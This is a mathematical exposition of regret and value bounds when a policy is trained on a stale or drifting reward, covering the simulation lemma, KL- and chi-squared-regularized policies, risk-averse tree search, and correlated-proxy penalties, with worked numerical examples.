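This is the reward-only case of the simulation lemma, which *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) credits to Kearns and Singh (2002). The full lemma compares one policy in two environments, a real one and an imperfect model of it.

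The lemma also limits the greedy policy's regret. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy under the current reward and $\hat\pi$ the greedy one. Adding and subtracting their stale values gives

$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)=\big[V(\pi^*)-\hat V(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\hat V(\pi^*)-\hat V(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\hat V(\hat\pi)-V(\hat\pi)\big].$$

Each outer bracket is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The middle one cannot be positive, because no policy has a higher stale value than the greedy policy. Regret is therefore at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) uses the same three brackets for the general case.

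Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$. Then the highest possible value is 10, no policy's value changes by more than 1, and the greedy policy loses at most 2. It loses exactly 2 if there is a single state with two equally good actions, and the reward for the action it takes falls by 0.1 while the reward for the other rises by 0.1. The loss is then 0.2 at every step, which adds up to 2 after discounting.

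The running example has one step, so the bound on the greedy policy's regret doesn't include the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$. The bound is 1.8 in the collapse, where the actual regret is 0.6, and 0.4 in the mild fall, where the actual regret is 0.

We can remove part of that slack by adding a constant to the stale reward before measuring the drift, since only differences in reward matter. The best constant makes the largest rise and the largest fall equal in size, which replaces $\varepsilon$ with half the spread of the drift, $(\max d-\min d)/2$. In the collapse, only C's reward changed, by 0.9, so the corrected $\varepsilon$ is 0.45 and the bound drops to 0.9. In the mild fall, the corrected $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and the bound is 0.2.

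### Why errors in transitions cost more

When the environment's transitions may be wrong too, the lemma has a second term. For rewards between 0 and 1, Lobel and Parr give it as

$$|V(\pi)-\hat V(\pi)|\le\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\varepsilon_T/2$ is the largest amount of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states in one step. The effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ enters once for rewards and squared for transitions.

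The exact version of the lemma in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) shows why by splitting the difference in value into contributions from each step. A wrong reward contributes only its own error, but a wrong transition puts the process in a different state, so it contributes the difference in all the reward the policy would collect from there on, which can be as large as $1/(1-\gamma)$.

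Lobel and Parr also show that the second term is too pessimistic over long horizons, because it counts the same misplaced probability again at each later step. They replace the whole bound with

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon_T/2)},$$

and construct a pair of environments that reaches it. In one, the process stays forever in a state that pays 1 per step. In the other, that state pays $1-\varepsilon$, and at each step the process leaks with probability $\varepsilon_T/2$ into a state that pays nothing. The leak acts like heavier discounting. With $\varepsilon_T=0$ the new bound reduces to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, so for reward error alone the old one was already the best possible.

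A reward error of 0.01 can reduce value by at most 1 percent of the highest possible value, whether $\gamma$ is 0.9 or 0.99. For a transition error of $\varepsilon_T=0.01$, which misplaces half a percent of the probability, even the improved bound allows a loss of 4.3 percent at $\gamma=0.9$ and 33 percent at $\gamma=0.99$.

Preference change is of the milder kind if people's new preferences affect only how they judge the system's behaviour. That condition holds for single answers, but it is less safe to assume for long conversations, where users' replies are part of the environment, because people who want different things may also reply differently.

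A long horizon can also magnify errors in an estimate of future value. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that write an answer token by token, guided by an estimate of how well each partial answer will turn out. In one example, the answer is a string of $H$ zeros and ones, the reward is the share of ones, the reference policy picks each token at random, and $\lambda=H$. The best regularized policy picks 1 about 73 percent of the time. If the estimate lags one token behind, it is never wrong by more than a factor of two, but it contains no information about the token being chosen. The system therefore keeps picking at random and loses at least 0.1 of regularized value, however long the string is.

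Rohatgi and colleagues show that the failure does not arise when the estimate is the exact value function of some other reward. Training against a stale reward meets this condition if the long-run values are computed correctly from it. Those values are correct for an old set of preferences, and their errors do not compound.

### The same bound for every policy

The limit $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ does not depend on $\pi$, so it is the same for the reference policy, the greedy policy and every policy between them. It therefore cannot show whether stronger optimization increases or reduces the loss. As optimization gets stronger, the gap between stale and current value widens in the collapse and narrows when the old default A falls, and it stays within the limit in both cases.

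If anything, the argument favours optimizing hard. Applied to an arbitrary policy, the three brackets give

$$V(\pi^*)-V(\pi)\le\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}+\big[\hat V(\hat\pi)-\hat V(\pi)\big].$$

The last bracket is the highest stale value minus the policy's stale value. It is zero for the greedy policy and positive for any policy with a lower stale value, so the greedy policy has the lowest bound on regret.

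The greedy policy's regret is zero if drift doesn't change which answer is best. Suppose the best answer leads the second best by $g$ in stale reward. Drift can reduce that lead by at most $2\varepsilon$, by lowering the first answer's reward by $\varepsilon$ and raising the second's by $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is below $g/2$, the first answer is still the best, and a penalty that keeps probability on other answers only reduces value. The same reasoning applies to long-run values over many steps, but the lead must then exceed $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in every state.

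In the running example, C leads B by 0.3, so the greedy policy is safe for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.15. The greedy policy loses nothing in the mild fall. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the mild fall seems to violate the condition, but the corrected figure of 0.1 satisfies it.

A developer might instead ask which policy has the best guaranteed value, if the drift may be anything up to $\varepsilon$. For any policy, the worst drift lowers every reward by $\varepsilon$, so the guaranteed value is

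$$\hat V(\pi)-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

The deduction is the same for every policy, so the greedy policy again has the highest guaranteed value. With $\varepsilon=0.2$ in the running example, that value is 0.8, compared with about 0.48 for the KL-regularized policy at $\lambda=3.4$ and 0.215 for the reference policy.

This result is less impressive than it looks, because the criterion guards against an equal fall in every reward, which would not change anyone's preference between two answers. The result also assumes that every answer's reward could have changed by up to the same amount. If some rewards could have changed more than others, maximizing $\hat r(a)-\varepsilon(a)$ would give the best guarantee, where $\varepsilon(a)$ is the most that the reward for answer $a$ could have changed. This can favour a slightly worse answer if people's views about it are more settled. Zhao, Ji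 and colleagues (2025) do something similar for sampling error in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*. Before training, they subtract an amount from each estimated reward, which is larger when the data provide less information about that reward.

### Splitting probability between close answers

Worst-case regret is a fairer test than worst-case value, because a uniform fall in rewards leaves regret unchanged. For a one-step problem it has a simple formula. The most damaging drift raises one answer $b$ by $\varepsilon$, which makes it the best, and lowers all the others by $\varepsilon$. The policy then falls short of $b$ by

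$$\hat r(b)-\hat V(\pi)+2\varepsilon\,(1-\pi(b)),$$

and worst-case regret is the largest such figure over all answers $b$.

Suppose two answers tie for the highest stale reward. A greedy policy that always picks one of them can lose up to $2\varepsilon$ if the other turns out to be better. A more cautious policy that mixes the two evenly can lose at most $\varepsilon$, half as much, because it gives the better answer half the time, whichever one that is.

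An even mixture helps less as the number of tied answers grows. With $n$ of them, the risk is $2\varepsilon(1-1/n)$, which is $1.8\varepsilon$ for ten answers and $1.98\varepsilon$ for a hundred. A language model usually has many answers of about equal quality, so spreading probability over all of them seems to reduce the risk very little. It reduces the risk more if the answers fall into a few groups whose rewards change together. For example, a hundred paraphrases of two opposing recommendations behave like two answers, so splitting probability evenly between the recommendations again halves the risk.

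Under the KL penalty, however, tied answers keep their proportions from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ rather than being split evenly. If the reference policy favours one of two tied answers by 99 to 1, so does the KL-regularized policy at any $\lambda$.

The strength of optimization matters when answers are close but not tied. Suppose the stale rewards of two answers differ by $g<2\varepsilon$. The safest policy makes the two possible regrets equal by giving the leading answer with probability $\tfrac12+g/4\varepsilon$. Its worst-case regret is $\varepsilon-g^2/4\varepsilon$, compared with $2\varepsilon-g$ for the greedy policy. For B and C with $\varepsilon=0.2$, the safest policy gives C with probability 7/8 and has a worst-case regret of 0.0875, compared with 0.1 for the greedy policy. Answer A is too far behind to affect these results.

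The formula for worst-case regret gives these figures for the KL-regularized policy in the full three-answer example:

| Optimization strength $\lambda$ | 0 | 5 | 10 | 13 | greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case regret, $\varepsilon=0.2$ | 0.965 | 0.488 | 0.184 | 0.088 | 0.100 |
| Worst-case regret, $\varepsilon=0.9$ | 2.295 | 1.385 | 1.116 | 1.314 | 1.500 |

With small drift, the greedy policy's worst-case loss is about 0.012 above the lowest achievable, while stopping at $\lambda=5$ puts it 0.4 above. With large drift a penalty does help, and the best strength, near $\lambda=9.6$, lowers the worst-case loss from 1.5 to about 1.08. This is still much stronger optimization than $\lambda=3.4$, where current value peaks in the collapse. The best strength is higher because the worst case covers every drift of that size, including those in which C has become even better and a cautious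 policy gives it too rarely.

### A bound that depends on optimization strength

There is a general bound on regret in which $\lambda$ does appear. It holds for one-step problems, and it depends on how often the reference policy already gives the answer that is now best. Call that answer $a^*$ and let

$$L=\log\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^*)}.$$

$L$ is also the KL divergence from the reference policy of a policy that always gives $a^*$.

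The proof goes through the penalized objective under the current reward, $J(\pi)=V(\pi)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})/\lambda$. Its maximizer is $\pi^r_\lambda$, the counterpart of $\pi_\lambda$ for the current reward. Any other policy falls short of the maximum by exactly the penalty's weight times a KL divergence, an identity that Rohatgi and colleagues also rely on:

$$J(\pi^r_\lambda)-J(\pi)=\frac1\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^r_\lambda).$$

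Always giving $a^*$ scores $r(a^*)-L/\lambda$ on this objective, and that cannot exceed the maximum. Hence

$$r(a^*)-\frac L\lambda\;\le\;J(\pi^r_\lambda)\;=\;J(\pi_\lambda)+\frac1\lambda\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\lambda\,\|\,\pi^r_\lambda)\;\le\;V(\pi_\lambda)+\frac1\lambda\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\lambda\,\|\,\pi^r_\lambda).$$

The last step drops the penalty that $\pi_\lambda$ itself pays, which is never negative. Rearranging gives

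$$r(a^*)-V(\pi_\lambda)\;\le\;\frac L\lambda+\frac1\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\lambda\,\|\,\pi^r_\lambda).$$

What remains is to limit the divergence between the policy trained on the old reward and the one trained on the new. The second is proportional to the first times $e^{\lambda d(a)}$, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\lambda\,\|\,\pi^r_\lambda)=\log\mathbb E_{\pi_\lambda}\big[e^{\lambda d}\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb E_{\pi_\lambda}[d].$$

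Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random quantities, limits the right-hand side to $\lambda^2(\max d-\min d)^2/8$. The drift lies between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, so this is at most $\lambda^2\varepsilon^2/2$, and the result is

$$\text{regret of }\pi_\lambda\;\le\;\frac L\lambda+\frac{\lambda\varepsilon^2}{2}.$$

The first term is the loss from not moving far enough from the reference policy, and it falls as optimization gets stronger. The second term comes from the drift and rises. Their sum has a minimum of $\varepsilon\sqrt{2L}$ at $\lambda=\sqrt{2L}/\varepsilon$. This is less than the greedy policy's $2\varepsilon$ only if $L<2$, so $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^*)$ must exceed $e^{-2}\approx0.135$.

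The condition holds in the collapse, where B is now the best answer and has reference probability 0.35. The regularized policy's bound is lowest at $\lambda\approx1.6$, where it is 1.30, compared with 1.8 for the greedy policy. Their actual regrets are 0.26 and 0.6. The condition fails in the mild fall, where C is still the best answer but has a reference probability of only 0.05. The regularized bound is 0.49, worse than the greedy bound of 0.40. The greedy policy actually loses nothing, and the regularized policy loses about 0.02 at the $\lambda$ that minimizes its bound.

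Developers can't look up $L$, because it depends on which answer is best now. For a language model the condition also looks hopeless at first, since any particular answer of a few hundred words has a tiny probability. But the proof works just as well for a set $S$ of good answers. If each is within $\delta$ of the best, the bound becomes

$$\delta+\frac1\lambda\log\frac1{\pi_{\text{ref}}(S)}+\frac{\lambda\varepsilon^2}2.$$

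A reference policy that gives a nearly best answer one time in five therefore has a guarantee of about $1.8\varepsilon+\delta$, even if it almost never repeats an answer word for word.

The figure of 0.135 comes from comparing two upper bounds, though, and a lower upper bound does not prove lower regret. With $n$ tied answers and an even reference policy, the regularized policy's true worst case is $2\varepsilon(1-1/n)$, which is below $2\varepsilon$ for every $n$. The bound $\varepsilon\sqrt{2\log n}$ is below $2\varepsilon$ only up to $n=7$, but the policy does not change abruptly at $n=8$.

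For the same reason, the rising second term does not show that loss rises with strength. It grows without limit only because the bound from Hoeffding's lemma is too loose to be useful when $\lambda$ is large. The divergence divided by $\lambda$ never exceeds $2\varepsilon$, so beyond $\lambda=4/\varepsilon$ the second term exceeds any loss the drift could cause. In the mild fall, regret drops to zero as $\lambda$ increases.

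For a fixed $\lambda$, halving the drift cuts the bound $\lambda\varepsilon^2/2$ to a quarter, but this bound only limits the loss relative to $\pi^r_\lambda$, which is the best policy under the penalty. At small $\lambda$, the two policies being compared are almost the same because both are close to the reference policy, and both may be far from the best policy without the penalty. The term $L/\lambda$ accounts for this additional loss. When $\lambda$ is chosen to minimize the total bound, that total is proportional to $\varepsilon$, as it was for the greedy policy.

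The same choice of measure explains some results about how much data training needs. Zhao and colleagues show that halving the loss takes about twice the data when loss is measured on the penalized objective, but at least four times the data when it is measured on plain reward. Their proof uses a bound of $\lambda$ times an average squared reward error, which is similar to the term derived here. The faster rate does hold for the penalized objective, but people judge the system by plain reward.

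### A planner that knows only the present

The argument that caution cannot improve guaranteed value assumed that transitions are fixed and that exposure to drift is equal everywhere. Lecarpentier and Rachelson (2019), in *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, drop both assumptions, and in their experiment caution can help considerably. Their planner has an accurate model of the current environment, but its only information about future changes is a limit on how fast rewards and transitions can change.

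With fixed transitions, a reward that changes by at most $\rho$ per time step drifts by at most $k\rho$ over a lag of $k$ steps, so the simulation lemma applies with $\varepsilon=k\rho$. Lecarpentier and Rachelson state a similar bound for changing transitions by adding the two rates of change. Their bound fails in the leaking environment from before, with $\gamma=0.9$, states one unit apart and a leak that goes from zero to 0.01 in one time step. Value falls from 10 to about 9.17, a difference of 0.83, but their formula allows only 0.1. The proof wrongly assumes that a bounded value function also changes slowly from state to state. Their experiment does not depend on the formula, because the planner searches far enough ahead to reach states where the episode ends.

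The planner, Risk-Averse Tree-Search (RATS), builds a tree of possible futures. It chooses the best action at each of its own decisions and assumes that the environment responds with the worst change the rate limit permits by that time. This change shifts as much probability as possible toward the worst next state and lowers the reward. RATS takes the action with the best worst-case value, receives an updated model of the environment, and plans again. The reward is lowered by the same amount for every action at a given depth, so this does not affect the choice between plans of equal length. RATS is more cautious about some plans than others because of their transitions and how soon they end.

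Lecarpentier and Rachelson tested RATS on a grid with a bridge on either side of the starting point. Reaching the goal at the end of either bridge earns 1, falling into a hole costs 1, and both end the episode. The right-hand goal is nearer and so worth more after discounting. At first every move succeeds. As time passes, a bridge may become slippery, until the agent slips up or down with probability 0.45 each. They compared RATS with a planner that treats the present environment as permanent and with one that knows the true future. For each planner they recorded the average return over 96 episodes, and the average over the worst 5 percent of them:

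| Which bridge becomes slippery | RATS | Present taken as permanent | True future known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left only: average | −0.026 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Left only: worst 5 percent | −0.81 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Both, equally: average | −0.032 | −0.46 | −0.077 |
| Both, equally: worst 5 percent | −0.81 | −0.90 | −0.81 |
| Right only: average | 0.67 | −0.78 | 0.66 |
| Right only: worst 5 percent | 0.095 | −0.90 | −0.033 |

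RATS always starts to the left, where the goal is further away but the route is safer if the ground becomes slippery. The planner that assumes present conditions are permanent always starts to the right. Compared with that planner, RATS scores about 0.5 lower if only the left bridge deteriorates and about 1.45 higher if only the right one does. Small differences in the table mean little, because RATS twice comes out slightly ahead of the planner with access to future conditions, which should have the highest average in every case. The results for the worst 5 percent of the 96 episodes also rest on only about five episodes.

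Caution helps here because the same amount of slipping does more harm on one route than on the other. This difference can't be seen in the present environment, where every move still succeeds. A planner that receives fresh information at every step can correct most mistakes, but not a fall into a hole, which ends the episode. Training a language model to give single answers against a reward with a uniform limit on drift involves neither this unequal harm nor irreversible mistakes of this kind. RATS is also cautious in a different sense from a KL penalty. It looks for plans that still work after bad changes, however unusual those plans are, and has no reference policy to stay close to.

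Later tests suggest that worst-case planning suits some environments much better than others. In *NS-Gym*, Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran RATS and five other methods on several standard tasks. In one set of runs, they changed how reliably the agent moves in its intended direction without notifying the planners, which kept using the outdated model. The table gives average rewards after that reliability changed to 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. The two comparison methods are Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures without assuming the worst, and AlphaZero, which adds a trained neural network to such a search.

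| Task | RATS | Monte Carlo tree search | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 0.60, 0.88, 0.97 | 0.11, 0.25, 0.53 | 0.06, 0.25, 0.39 |
| Bridge | −0.98, 0.05, −0.01 | −0.58, −0.18, 0.64 | −0.26, 0.58, 0.92 |
| Cliff Walking | −778, −315, −232 | −1594, −1217, −774 | −544, 7, 64 |

On Frozen Lake, RATS had the best result at two of the three settings and the second best at the other, which Keplinger and colleagues attribute to the agent's greater exposure to unpredictable movement on that task. On Cliff Walking, it beat plain tree search but fell far behind AlphaZero. On Bridge, the kind of task Lecarpentier and Rachelson used to demonstrate RATS, it did worst of all the methods when movement was least reliable. When movement was most reliable, it averaged −0.01 with a standard error of 0.01. Such a small spread suggests that in most episodes it reached neither a goal nor a hole,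 and was too cautious to cross a bridge that other planners crossed with little trouble.

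## How distance from the reference policy exposes a policy to change

The bound on regret was the same for every policy because it compared each one with the best possible policy. Developers often want to know only whether the trained policy is better than the model they started from. By that measure, a change in preferences cannot hurt a policy that is identical to the starting model, and it can do more harm the further the policy is from that model.

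### Splitting the improvement in two

The performance-difference lemma compares two policies one action at a time. Let $V_{\text{ref}}(s)$ be the discounted reward that the reference policy collects on average from state $s$ onwards. Let $Q_{\text{ref}}(s,a)$ be the same quantity when the agent first takes action $a$ and only then follows the reference policy. The difference, $A_{\text{ref}}(s,a)=Q_{\text{ref}}(s,a)-V_{\text{ref}}(s)$, is the advantage of $a$, or what a single departure from the reference policy gains. For any policy $\pi$,

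$$V(\pi)-V(\pi_{\text{ref}})=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,A_{\text{ref}}(s,a).$$

*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) credits the lemma to Howard (1960) and to Kakade and Langford (2002). The proof in *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) follows a run of the new policy. On average, the advantage at step $t$ equals $r_t+\gamma V_{\text{ref}}(s_{t+1})-V_{\text{ref}}(s_t)$. When these expressions are multiplied by $\gamma^t$ and summed over the steps, each $V_{\text{ref}}(s_{t+1})$ cancels against the same term in the next step, which leaves the discounted reward of the run minus $V_{\text{ref}}(s_0)$. Averaging over runs gives the lemma.

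For a fixed policy, $Q$ and $V$ are linear in the reward. Since $r=\hat r+d$, the advantage under the current reward is the advantage under the stale reward plus an advantage computed with the drift in place of a reward. The improvement splits in the same way:

$$V(\pi)-V(\pi_{\text{ref}})=\big[\hat V(\pi)-\hat V(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]+D(\pi),\qquad D(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\big(\mu_\pi-\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big)(s,a)\,d(s,a).$$

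The bracket is the predicted improvement under the stale reward, and $D$ is the drift term. For single answers, $D$ is $\mathbb E_\pi[d]-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[d]$, the average drift of the new policy's answers minus that of the reference policy's. If every reward falls by the same amount, the change cancels out.

In the collapse, the KL-regularized policy at $\lambda=3.4$ has a predicted improvement of 0.263, which drift reduces by 0.164 to 0.099. The greedy policy has a predicted improvement of 0.585, but drift reduces it by 0.855, so the policy ends 0.27 below the reference policy. Drift can also help: when the old default answer, A, falls in value, the greedy policy's drift term is $+0.12$, because training has moved the policy away from the answer people grew tired of.

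### Three limits on the drift term

Developers don't know $d$, but they can bound $D$ by combining a measure of the drift with a measure of how far the policy has moved. Three such combinations are useful for single answers.

The simplest uses the range of the drift. Moving a unit of probability from one answer to another changes the average drift by at most $\max d-\min d$. Pinsker's inequality says that the total probability moved is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, where KL is the divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Hence

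$$|D(\pi)|\le(\max d-\min d)\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}.$$

The range may be set by one very unusual answer, so a bound based on the tails of the drift can be tighter. Suppose that, among answers drawn from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the drift has tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation $\kappa$. Formally, $\log\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{t(d-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[d])}]\le\kappa^2t^2/2$ for every $t$. The inequality that limited the gain in reward in Aouad and colleagues' law then applies to drift, with $\kappa$ as the standard deviation:

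$$|D(\pi)|\le\kappa\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}.$$

Hoeffding's lemma allows $\kappa$ to be half the range, and with that value the tail bound turns into the range bound.

A third bound uses the variance of the drift and a different measure of distance, the χ² divergence:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_a\frac{\pi(a)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}-1.$$

Like KL divergence, it is zero when the policies are equal, but it grows much faster when $\pi$ often gives an answer that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ rarely gives. Write the drift term as an average under the reference policy,

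$$D(\pi)=\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\Big(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}-1\Big)\big(d-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[d]\big)\Big],$$

and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

$$|D(\pi)|\le\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\;\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(d)}.$$

In the collapse, the range of the drift is 0.9, the smallest valid $\kappa$ is 0.352, and the standard deviation under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is 0.196:

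| Optimization strength $\lambda$ | 2 | 3.4 | 10 | greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.16 | 0.44 | 1.90 | 3.00 |
| χ² divergence | 0.36 | 1.11 | 10.1 | 19 |
| Actual loss from drift | 0.079 | 0.164 | 0.620 | 0.855 |
| Range bound | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 1.10 |
| Tail bound | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| χ² bound | 0.118 | 0.206 | 0.624 | 0.855 |

The χ² bound is the tightest here because the drift affects a rare answer. If the drift instead lowers the reward for the common answer A, the χ² bound for the greedy policy is 0.43, which is looser than the range bound of 0.24.

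All three bounds grow with optimization strength. The derivative of the KL divergence of $\pi_\lambda$ with respect to $\lambda$ is $\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_\lambda}(\hat r)$, which is never negative. The definition of $\pi_\lambda$ also gives $1+\chi^2=Z_{2\lambda}/Z_\lambda^2$. The logarithm of this ratio has derivative $2(\mathbb E_{\pi_{2\lambda}}[\hat r]-\mathbb E_{\pi_\lambda}[\hat r])$, which is never negative because the average stale reward rises with $\lambda$.

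The χ² bound is also attainable for any policy. A drift proportional to $1-\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which lowers the rewards of exactly those answers that training made more common, meets it with equality. So if we know only the variance of the drift under the reference policy, the largest possible loss relative to that policy is exactly $\sqrt{\chi^2\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(d)}$. Optimization exposes a policy to change in the sense that this largest possible loss rises with $\lambda$.

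The guaranteed improvement is the promised improvement minus this loss. A developer who knew only that the drift had a standard deviation of 0.196 could be sure of some improvement at any strength up to about $\lambda=6.6$. The guaranteed improvement peaks at 0.057, near $\lambda=3.6$.

### Small on average, large on rare answers

A policy that stays at the reference has no exposure to drift, but it can still have large regret. In the mild fall, for example, the reference policy is 0.395 worse than the best answer. The uniform bound limited regret rather than exposure, so it does not contradict this section, even though it seemed to favour the greedy policy.

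The two approaches also measure drift differently. A uniform bound assumes that no answer's reward has changed by more than $\varepsilon$, so the drift term can never exceed $2\varepsilon$, however far the policy moves. A small variance under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ sets no such limit. A standard deviation of 0.05 allows the reward to change by 0.23 for an answer with probability 0.05, and by 50 for an answer with probability one in a million.

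*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves that a proxy with high average accuracy can still be disastrous to optimize. The proof uses a finite set of $N$ world states with true values between 0 and 1, and a proxy that may be wrong about some share of the states. A proxy is catastrophic if unlimited optimization against it drives true value to its minimum, whatever the starting distribution and optimization method. If true values vary and no state has the perfect value of 1, an error on a single state, a share of $1/N$, is enough for a catastrophic proxy to exist.

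Cross and colleagues construct a proxy that gives the worst state a value of 1. Their example is a railway junction with two switches. Three of the four settings have true values of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth causes a crash and has a true value of 0. The proxy matches people's values for the first three but gives the crash a value of 1. If people regard some states as perfect and the true values take at least three levels, the proxy must also be wrong about every perfect state. For a continuous world, they add a spike to the proxy over the worst point. The spike can be so thin that the proxy passes any test of average agreement that doesn't require perfect agreement.

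These theorems show that a catastrophic proxy exists but, as Cross and colleagues state, not how likely training is to produce one. The equivalent for preference change would be people turning completely against the answer that used to score highest.

The theorem fits the χ² bound closely. Suppose the reference policy gives a million answers equally often, and only the top-scoring one has lost a full point of reward. The standard deviation of the drift under the reference policy is 0.001. The greedy policy has a χ² divergence of 999,999, so the bound on its loss is almost exactly 1, which matches its actual loss.

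In the same case, a policy with a KL divergence of 1 can give the bad answer 9.5 percent of the time, while one with a χ² divergence of 1 can give it only 0.1 percent of the time. Part of that difference arises because the two divergences are on different scales. KL never exceeds $\log(1+\chi^2)$, so a χ² limit of 1 also keeps KL to at most about 0.69. But a KL limit of 0.69 alone would still allow the bad answer 6.8 percent of the time.

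### A similar bound for mismatch

Tang and colleagues use almost the same inequality for a reward model's own errors. Their full bound covers the difference between the score that developers measure on a sample and the true value of the penalized objective. With $n$ prompts, $m$ answers to each and confidence $1-\delta$, the difference is at most

$$\Big(1+\frac{2\tau}{\lambda}\Big)\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2nm}}\right)+\sqrt{1+\chi^2}\;e_{\text{rms}}+\frac1\lambda\,\mathbb E\big|\ell-\ell^\tau\big|.$$

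The first term is sampling error. The second is the limit on mismatch given earlier, where $e_{\text{rms}}$ is the reward model's root-mean-square error and $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$ is the coverage coefficient. The last term comes from clipping. Developers often estimate the KL penalty from log-ratios $\ell=\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and clip them to the range $[-\tau,\tau]$. The clipped log-ratio, $\ell^\tau$, makes the estimate steadier but changes the objective.

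With 1,000 prompts, four answers per prompt, $\lambda=10$ and $\tau=5$, the sampling error is at most 0.14 with 95 percent confidence. Using 100 times as many prompts would reduce this bound to 0.014 without changing the other two terms. Tang and colleagues also split the coverage coefficient into one factor for unfamiliar prompts and another for unfamiliar answers, which need different remedies.

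The middle term, "reward shift", covers only distribution mismatch, because the target reward never changes. The algebra would still hold if the target were the current reward. The error $e_{\text{rms}}$ would then grow as people changed their minds, even if the reward model still predicted every old comparison correctly. Testing the model on held-out comparisons from the original period would not reveal this larger error.

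### A penalty that depends on correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn the χ² bound into a training objective. They assume that the proxy and true rewards have a known correlation $\rho>0$ among the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Let $\hat\sigma$ and $\sigma$ be the standard deviations of the stale and current rewards there. After rescaling both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the stale reward minus $\rho$ times the current one has variance $1-\rho^2$. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz to that difference gives

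$$\frac{V(\pi)-V(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sigma}\;\ge\;\frac1\rho\left[\frac{\hat V(\pi)-\hat V(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\hat\sigma}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right].$$

Maximizing the right-hand side means maximizing $\hat V(\pi)-\hat\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$, which is stale value minus a penalty whose weight depends on the correlation.

This objective does well in the running example. In the collapse, $\rho$ is 0.71, and the policy that maximizes the objective gives B 79 percent of the time, C 21 percent and A never. Its current value is 0.57, while the KL-regularized policy peaks at 0.47. The objective uses the correlation but no information about which answer changed. It does better because the χ² penalty is large for making a rare answer common but small for dropping a common one. The KL-regularized policy at its peak still gives A 18 percent of the time. In the mild fall, $\rho$ is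 0.99, the penalty is small and the greedy policy maximizes the objective, which is again the right choice.

If correlation falls with time, the penalty should grow with the age of the estimate. Suppose the stale reward was exactly right when developers fitted it, and its correlation with current preferences then falls by a factor of 0.95 each month. The factor $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ is 0.31 after one month, 0.68 after six and 0.84 after a year. Most of the growth comes early, because the square root is steepest when $\rho$ is close to 1. The monthly rate is only illustrative, but under any steady decay of this kind, a penalty tuned on fresh data soon becomes too weak for the guarantee to hold.

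The guarantee can also be too conservative. Laidlaw and colleagues show that, for any correlation below 1, there is a problem in which some policy improves both rewards but no policy makes the right-hand side positive.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, tighten the bound by finding the worst reward that has correlation $\rho$ with the proxy. The current reward, in standardized units, is $\rho$ times the stale one plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. Let $m$ be the promised improvement divided by $\hat\sigma$. The part of the policy's movement that follows the stale reward can't pick up any of the remainder, so only $\chi^2-m^2$ counts as exposure:

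$$\frac{V(\pi)-V(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sigma}\;\ge\;\rho\,m-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-m^2}.$$

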